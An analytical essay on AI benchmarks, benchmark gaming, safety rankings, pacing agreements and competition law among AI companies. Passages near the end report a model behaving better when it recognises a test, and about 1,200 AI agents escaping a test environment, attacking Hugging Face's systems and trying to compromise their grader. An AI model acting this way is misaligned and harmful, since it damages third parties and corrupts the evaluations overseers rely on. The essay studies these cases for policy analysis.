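Leading developers still report results on some of the same older benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which of its 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 releases from April 2025 to March 2026. It lists the multiple-choice test MMLU for seven of them and MMLU-Pro, a harder version, for an eighth. But the strongest models had been answering most MMLU questions correctly for some time, so their scores on it do little to show which is ahead.

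The most useful comparisons therefore come from outsiders such as Arena and ARC Prize, which test models from many companies in the same way. Because developers can choose from so many tests, each one probably puts less pressure on them. But having so many tests also makes it harder to measure how far apart rivals are, and so harder to make agreements that depend on knowing this, such as the pact Stafford and Trager describe.

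### Rankings as national scores

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, they were the first AI developers to announce results that year. The best American models had solved five of the six problems a year earlier, so the announcements could have given the impression that China had moved ahead.

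But Jurnalul points out that the Olympiad's judges marked only the two Chinese models. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that four other models also scored 42 out of 42 on the same problems. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot, another Chinese company. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked their answers, so these results are less certain than the official ones. Even so, the official list mainly showed which companies had submitted answers for marking, so a table of countries based on it would have been misleading.

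American companies lead in broader comparisons, though not by much. The strongest closed models, whose parameters are private, are American, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to estimate how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in early December. He estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

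The size of the gap depends on the test. In October the research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). These estimates leave out any stronger models that companies keep for their own use, and a company that publishes its model's parameters isn't necessarily less capable than one that doesn't. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States.

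Even an accurate measure of the gap wouldn't show how much benchmarks had widened or narrowed it. Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, which would hold them back whatever tests they used. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Funding also affects the gap, because it pays for chips, data and researchers.

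In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training their own models on American models' answers. Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that, according to one US official, Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one reason among several.

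Benchmarks can make these other advantages more effective. A company that is behind can use a shared test to find its model's weakest skill, train the model on a rival model's answers and then check whether the training worked. If the score rises, the test, the chips and the copied answers have all contributed, but the score doesn't measure how much each contributed. Rankings can also affect funding. A government that sees a leaderboard as a national defeat might react much as the US did to Sputnik and pay for more chips. The spending would then appear to have closed the gap, even though the leaderboard had prompted the spending.

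## Does publishing a new capability benchmark speed up AI development?

A capability benchmark, which measures what an AI system can do, could help a company that is behind find its model's weakest skill. That would give people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly a reason not to publish one. Yet some well-known capability benchmarks come from groups that worry about the dangers of AI, and people who share that worry disagree about whether these tests do more good than harm.

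Charlie Guthmann (2026) asked *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk. ("EV" is expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood.) Guthmann wrote that benchmarks improve forecasts, help people decide when to raise the alarm, help them choose which defences to build, and provide measuring tools that an international treaty would need. The first downside Guthmann listed was faster AI development.

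Michael Dickens replied that this was "the biggest con by far". Nick Laing thought benchmarks encouraged investment, gave companies better ways to measure progress, and added to "the race dynamic" by giving them clear targets. Both also doubted the benefits. Dickens argued that when a test reveals a new danger, safety researchers raise concerns and the people with power ignore them. Laing expected policy to change only after an obvious leap in ability or an incident that affected the public.

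Benchmark makers are more hopeful. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created a test of freelance work to help people "proactively navigate AI-driven labor automation" (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its mission is to help AI researchers and the public understand what AI can do. Defenders of public benchmarks also argue that companies would test their models privately anyway, so a public test mainly informs everyone else.

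In 2023 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy was about to pay for new capability benchmarks, and asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether it should. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. The funder had told them it expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were greater. So some supporters and opponents of benchmarks agree that benchmarks speed up AI, but disagree about how much and about whether anyone will act on the warnings they provide.

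There is some evidence that governments pay attention to benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre report that benchmarks have an increasingly prominent role in regulation. Dickens and Laing doubt that a bad result would make a government slow AI down, and this finding doesn't show that it would.

### How a test could speed up development

A public test could speed up AI by directing researchers' effort, by supplying tasks for training, or by attracting money.

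There is fairly good evidence that benchmarks influence what developers work on. Image-recognition researchers changed methods after the 2012 ImageNet contest, and language-model developers tend to improve most on the skills where Arena shows them furthest behind. But redirecting effort doesn't necessarily speed up AI as a whole. If a new coding benchmark persuades a company to move 50 engineers from writing to coding, its model will get better at coding sooner and at writing later. Overall progress speeds up only if the benchmark also makes people work harder, waste less effort or choose a skill that helps with everything else. Coding may be such a skill, because AI developers can use a better coding model in their own research.

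*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they could no longer reliably separate the best models. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between how saturated a benchmark was and how often it appeared in companies' technical reports. This is only weak evidence against the idea that benchmarks saturate faster when developers target them. The study measured how close the top five models' scores were, not how quickly scores rose, and most of the benchmarks were already widely used, which left few neglected ones for comparison.

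Of the ways a benchmark might speed up AI development, supplying tasks to train on is the easiest to demonstrate, but it may matter least. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an informal check in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The model had probably seen the older problems in training. Memorising leaked answers raises a model's score but does little to speed up AI development, because it does not make the model much more capable.

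A company may learn more from the way a test is built than from its questions. Buying 550 past projects from freelancers for the freelance test cost an average of $41 each, or about $22,500 in total. Checking the projects and paying people to judge the results cost extra. An AI developer could easily afford to do the same on a far larger scale and train on what it bought. That supports the argument that companies don't need outsiders to write tests for them, although a published method might still save them time or give them the idea.

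The third way a benchmark could speed up development is by attracting investment. In January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks, citing measurements by the evaluation group METR. So some investors do use benchmark results to argue for investment. But Sequoia might have been just as enthusiastic without METR's measurements, since by then investors could also look at AI companies' sales. Guthmann was unsure whether benchmarks would raise or lower investment, because a disappointing score can reduce it.

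### The Remote Labor Index

The freelance test, called the Remote Labor Index, shows how much the impression a benchmark gives can change in a year. It has 240 projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan, which took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attempt the same projects. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

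In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for the model's successor on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. An investor could have used the first figure to argue that AI was overhyped and the last to argue the opposite. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

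The score rose quickly after the benchmark came out, but that doesn't show that the benchmark caused the rise. Anthropic's models were improving at many things. Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9% on the index. Between those versions, Anthropic's score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, and its score on reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. A generally better model would explain all three increases, whereas special preparation for freelance projects would explain only the increase on the index.

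The Center for AI Safety also changed the testing conditions for its mid-2026 results. It gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was normally $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Some of the rise to 15.8% therefore came from better tools and more computing, but the Center did not report how much.

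A score that counts only complete successes can also hide earlier progress. If an agent's floor plans improve from useless to almost acceptable, its score stays at zero, and a small further improvement can then raise it sharply. In the paper that introduced the index, Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare agents' work directly. These comparisons showed steady improvement that had begun before any company could have aimed at the published test.

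To isolate the benchmark's effect, researchers would need similar work that no company had been told to aim at. Suppose the makers had collected two matched sets of projects, tossed a coin to decide which to publish as a benchmark, and kept the other secret. A year later they could test old and new models on both:

| | Published set | Secret set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model at the start | 2.5% | 2.5% |
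| Best model a year later, if publication mattered little | 41% | 39% |
| Best model a year later, if publication mattered a lot | 41% | 15% |

Even the last row would be ambiguous. Companies might have improved on the published set by neglecting the kind of work in the secret one, in which case the benchmark would have redirected progress without adding to it. But if training for the published set also improved performance on the secret set, the gap would understate the benchmark's effect. Researchers could reduce the first problem by repeating the experiment with many benchmarks, released at random times, and checking whether models improved faster overall after each release.

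A rougher comparison is possible with the existing index. It covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work listed by the freelance website Upwork, although its makers originally considered 43 suitable. Researchers could collect projects of the missing kinds and see whether models had improved more slowly on them. A difference would not be conclusive, because the makers didn't leave those kinds out at random, but it would be better evidence than a rising score alone.

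### Who owned FrontierMath

A benchmark can also help one company more than others. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems kept private so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

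In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

Epoch AI then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that formed the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract let Epoch AI tell contributors that an AI company was paying,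 and Epoch AI conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

The safeguard against misuse was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu had described this set as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch AI later said that OpenAI would get the questions and that the set was still being finalised. The o3 score had therefore not been independently checked against this set when OpenAI announced it.

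These statements don't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If OpenAI ran FrontierMath on ten experimental versions of a model, it could keep only the changes that helped. A rival that had to ask Epoch AI for each score could test its finished model but would find it much harder to use the benchmark in everyday research. The arrangement probably helped OpenAI relative to its rivals, though how much is unknown. An advantage for one company doesn't necessarily speed up the whole field.

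Both sides of the wider dispute can cite this episode. OpenAI paid for hard problems, which suggests that good tests are valuable to developers and that Laing is right to count them as tools. But if OpenAI could commission a test whenever it wanted, a public benchmark from an independent group would give it little that it couldn't buy. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before making the agreement, and explained that high-quality tests on this scale need a lot of money. This need for funding makes it harder for test makers to stay independent of the companies they test.

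### What privacy can and cannot prevent

Truong and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators keep a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring details secret but publish what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this to the SAT, a US university admissions test whose questions are secret beforehand, though its purpose and accuracy are studied in published research. They also point to face-recognition tests by NIST, which keeps its test pictures secret and has no product to sell.

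Testing a commercial model over the internet can leak the questions to its developer, so Truong and colleagues want benchmark authors to keep replacing hidden questions. They also review economic research in which uncertainty about a test can reduce gaming. In one model, candidates know that one of two scoring formulas will apply but not which, so they spread their effort across several skills. In other models, secrecy can backfire, for example when the organiser doesn't know what the candidates believe about the test.

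Keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't seem to keep it useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Saturation may also be a good sign, because a benchmark should stop separating models once they have really mastered the task.

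More importantly, hiding the questions affects only one of the three routes. It makes training on the test harder, but companies can still aim at the published goal and investors can still read the scores. To avoid directing effort or attracting money, an author would also have to hide the design or the scores, and the public would then learn much less.

A private test also makes its owner's business relationships matter more. Truong and colleagues cite Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to AI developers. Even if it never shares a question, its clients' training data may resemble its tests. Scale AI also runs the human judging for the Remote Labor Index, so it knows the hidden projects well. There is no evidence that it has misused them, but outsiders can't easily check. Publishing the test's design wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't show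 who has seen the content. In the case of FrontierMath, outsiders lacked information about the contract.

### Choosing how to release a test

An author who has written a hard test has several ways to release it:

| Release | What the public gets | What developers get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | Questions, scores and the ability to repeat the test | A target, training tasks and a progress meter they can use daily |
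| Hidden questions, public scores | Scores it has to take on trust | A target and occasional scores |
| Delayed release of questions | Scores now and a chance to check them later | A target now and training tasks later |
| Access for evaluators only | Whatever the evaluators choose to report | Little, unless evaluators share the test or its results |

Full release suits a test meant mainly to help researchers improve something the author wants improved. It works poorly for a warning system because companies can train on the questions, which makes later scores hard to interpret.

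The Remote Labor Index is close to the second option. It publishes ten projects and the software for judging them, and withholds 230 projects for scoring. Human judging also makes the test expensive to use for measuring daily progress, but perhaps not for long. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, but ranked the models in nearly the right order. Such a judge would probably be good enough for a developer that only wants to know whether its new version beats the old one.

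The effect of delayed release depends on whether the author delays the questions or the scores. Publishing questions after a year, once harder ones have replaced them, lets outsiders look for errors while giving developers mostly outdated material. Delaying the scores would make any warning they provide come too late. In November 2026, someone relying on year-old scores from the Remote Labor Index would have thought the best agents completed one project in 40, when the latest figure was about two in five.

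Restricting a test to evaluators such as government institutes makes most sense when the skill it measures is dangerous and the public doesn't need the details. A restricted test gives investors nothing to cite and companies no public ranking to compete for. But if Dickens is right that powerful people ignore the results, a private warning will be even easier to ignore than a public one. The public also couldn't tell whether the evaluators had found nothing or had found something and kept quiet.

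If public warnings have a reasonable chance of being heeded, keeping the questions hidden and publishing scores promptly looks like the best compromise for most tests. One more benchmark probably speeds up development only slightly where companies already have good private tests, and more where it is the first good measure of a skill they can sell. A sponsor's contract can override the author's choice about what to publish, so the author should settle who may see the questions, and whether the author may disclose this, before accepting the money.

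## Can shared safety tests direct competition toward safety?

The mushroom museum could redirect its teams' work by making a deadly error count fifty times as much as a harmless one. The argument for a "race to the top" among AI companies is based on the same idea. If customers, regulators and researchers can see whose models are safest, a company gains by being the safest and its rivals gain by catching up.

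In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how competition for staff can push companies toward safety. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

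Amodei is describing his own company's success, and job candidates have a reason to flatter it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much the practice matters.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race on capability as well as safety, and points out that Amodei himself says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

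Amodei's recruits compared practices they had heard about. A safety benchmark, which is meant to measure how reliably a system avoids harm or resists misuse, would let many more people compare companies. But it can improve safety only if it actually measures this, people act on the results, and companies can't easily raise their scores without making their systems safer.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

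In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. For each of dozens of language models, they combined the scores on ordinary capability benchmarks into one capability score. They then checked how closely this score correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation was strong for many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

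Suppose Amber trains a larger language model and does no safety work. The larger model has learned more facts, so it repeats fewer misconceptions and its TruthfulQA score rises. Users benefit, but Amber would have trained the larger model anyway, so the benchmark has given it no new reason to work on safety. Amber can now advertise the model as safer, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

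On some safety tests, more capable models scored worse. One tested for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and more capable models had more of it. A test like that is more useful for a race to the top, since a developer can't improve its score just by making the model more capable. However, a weak correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because the scores could be mostly noise. Checking for this correlation is therefore more useful for finding suspect benchmarks than for confirming that a benchmark is sound.

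A model may also behave well only because it recognises the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that about 13% of the time, this Anthropic model, released in September 2025, showed that it recognised the test, either by telling the evaluators or by refusing to answer. It generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, it misbehaved more often in some cases.

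Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. But a public ranking would not separate that part from the rest. If two models are equally safe in real use, the one that recognises more tests will rank higher, even if neither company has cheated.

In July 2026 some AI agents went further and attacked the test itself. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's account, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. An agent that controls the grader can give itself any score, so organisers who test the strongest models also need good computer security.

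Tests of dangerous skills can also help developers make models more capable. A developer needs to know whether its model can break into computers, but the developer could use the same tasks to train the model to hack better.

### Who would act on the scores?

Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks companies already have a strong reason to fix unsafe behaviour, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. This is plausible when the danger is to the customer. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files. But a customer loses little if the same model helps a stranger plan an attack, and may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. A safety ranking would therefore probably affect sales most for problems that customers can already see without it.

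Regulators could act on the other dangers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards, and that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes. Amodei also thinks voluntary action is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. A race to the top mainly rewards the companies near the front and does little about a company that is content to come last on safety.

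### Tests that rivals and governments have shared

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company gave the other access to models that were already on sale, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this pilot as an example of direct cooperation between rivals.

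Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of made-up facts, while its own models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Each company learned about a weakness that its own tests might have missed, and had a reason to fix it because the results were public. But customers were already using the models, so the tests came too late to affect their release.

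MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, and half of them are hidden. Each model gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on how often it gives unsafe answers compared with a set of reference models. In the first results, models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft got the second-highest grade, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got the grade below. Such broad grades discourage companies from competing over tiny differences, but they give a company little reason to improve once it has reached the same grade as its rivals.

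In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and then an OpenAI model before release. A wider network of institutes began a series of joint exercises in November 2024 by testing Meta's Llama 3.1. The network found that small differences in method could change the results, so two competent institutes can disagree about the same model. Until the institutes agree on a method, a company could choose whichever result looked better.

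Much cooperation happens out of public view. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In March 2025, the forum announced an agreement to share safety information, but Felstead notes that very few details are public. Such an arrangement can help members avoid one another's mistakes, but it can't start a race to the top, because customers and regulators never see which company did better.

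### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei called on companies not only to improve testing but also to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage.

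He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

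Evaluators make the other steps easier to check because they might notice secret acceleration, which can undo a mutual slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, this didn't commit him to any particular policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

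Altman's promise is a good example of a company publicly matching a rival's safety commitment. But OpenAI's own agents had caused the incident two months earlier, so the company had reasons to accept scrutiny whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI was also responding to a promise, not a safety score. The episode supports Amodei's claim that companies copy one another's practices, but is weak evidence that a safety benchmark would have the same effect.

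In early October, Anthropic released a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface, and Google announced a workplace agent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. These moves show that the companies were still competing hard for customers. They don't prove that the companies were insincere, because a company can release a small model it has already trained while slowing work on its most capable one.

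The evidence of slowing is firmer at Anthropic. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

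### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text. It commits each company to four layers of control:

| Layer | What the company agrees to do | What it can still decide |
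| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | Which tests to use and what counts as a bad result |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess the controls | Whom to choose and which method to use |
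| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Whether to publish the reports |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might make sense. For now, the accord isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

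The audits could catch dangerous mistakes, but they don't yet let anyone compare companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. It is as if Amber, Cobalt and Jade each hired a judge, let the judge choose the photographs, and had the results sent to their own managers. All three programs might improve, but outsiders couldn't tell which was best at avoiding deadly errors. The regular meetings could fix this if they produced a common test and a rule that companies must publish the results.

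Gan points out that the accord also sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Trump described the technology that day as a contest with "a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

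Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would go further. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. This would apply to every leading American developer, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying. Some politicians want stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

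### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, an evaluation group, shows how hard it is to open a company to outsiders. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

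Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrowly defined cuts. METR can then object in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review.

These limits partly protect trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Yet an evaluator who has worked inside several companies is best placed to compare them. Anthropic also worries that some details would help criminals, but that is a better reason to hide them from the public than from an evaluator.

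A company can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results, and the information it most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hold back criticism for fear of losing access. Thezvi welcomes the access the companies have granted but thinks it falls short of what they promised.

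### Competition law

American law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. Companies can usually share technical information about a danger, but they take a much greater legal risk if they agree to develop AI more slowly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the US authorities said sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

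Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law, because the combination could shut out newcomers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. OpenAI had already been discussing it with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

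However, coordinating on safety carries a real legal risk. On 18 September, four paying users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the chief executives' public agreement to slow down was an unlawful restraint on competition. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, because subscribers could get fewer improvements for the same price, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, since lawyers may advise a company to avoid any meeting that might lead to another lawsuit. Competition law therefore leaves the most room for sharing tests and the least for a joint slowdown, even though slowing down is what companies find hardest to do alone.

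Competition law can also help keep companies competing on safety. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could misuse a common safety standard in the same way. Suppose Amber, Cobalt and Jade agree that no program should call more than one deadly mushroom in 1,000 edible. Jade can still attract customers by lowering its rate to one in 10,000. But if the three also agree not to do better than the standard, Jade has no reason to lower its rate further.
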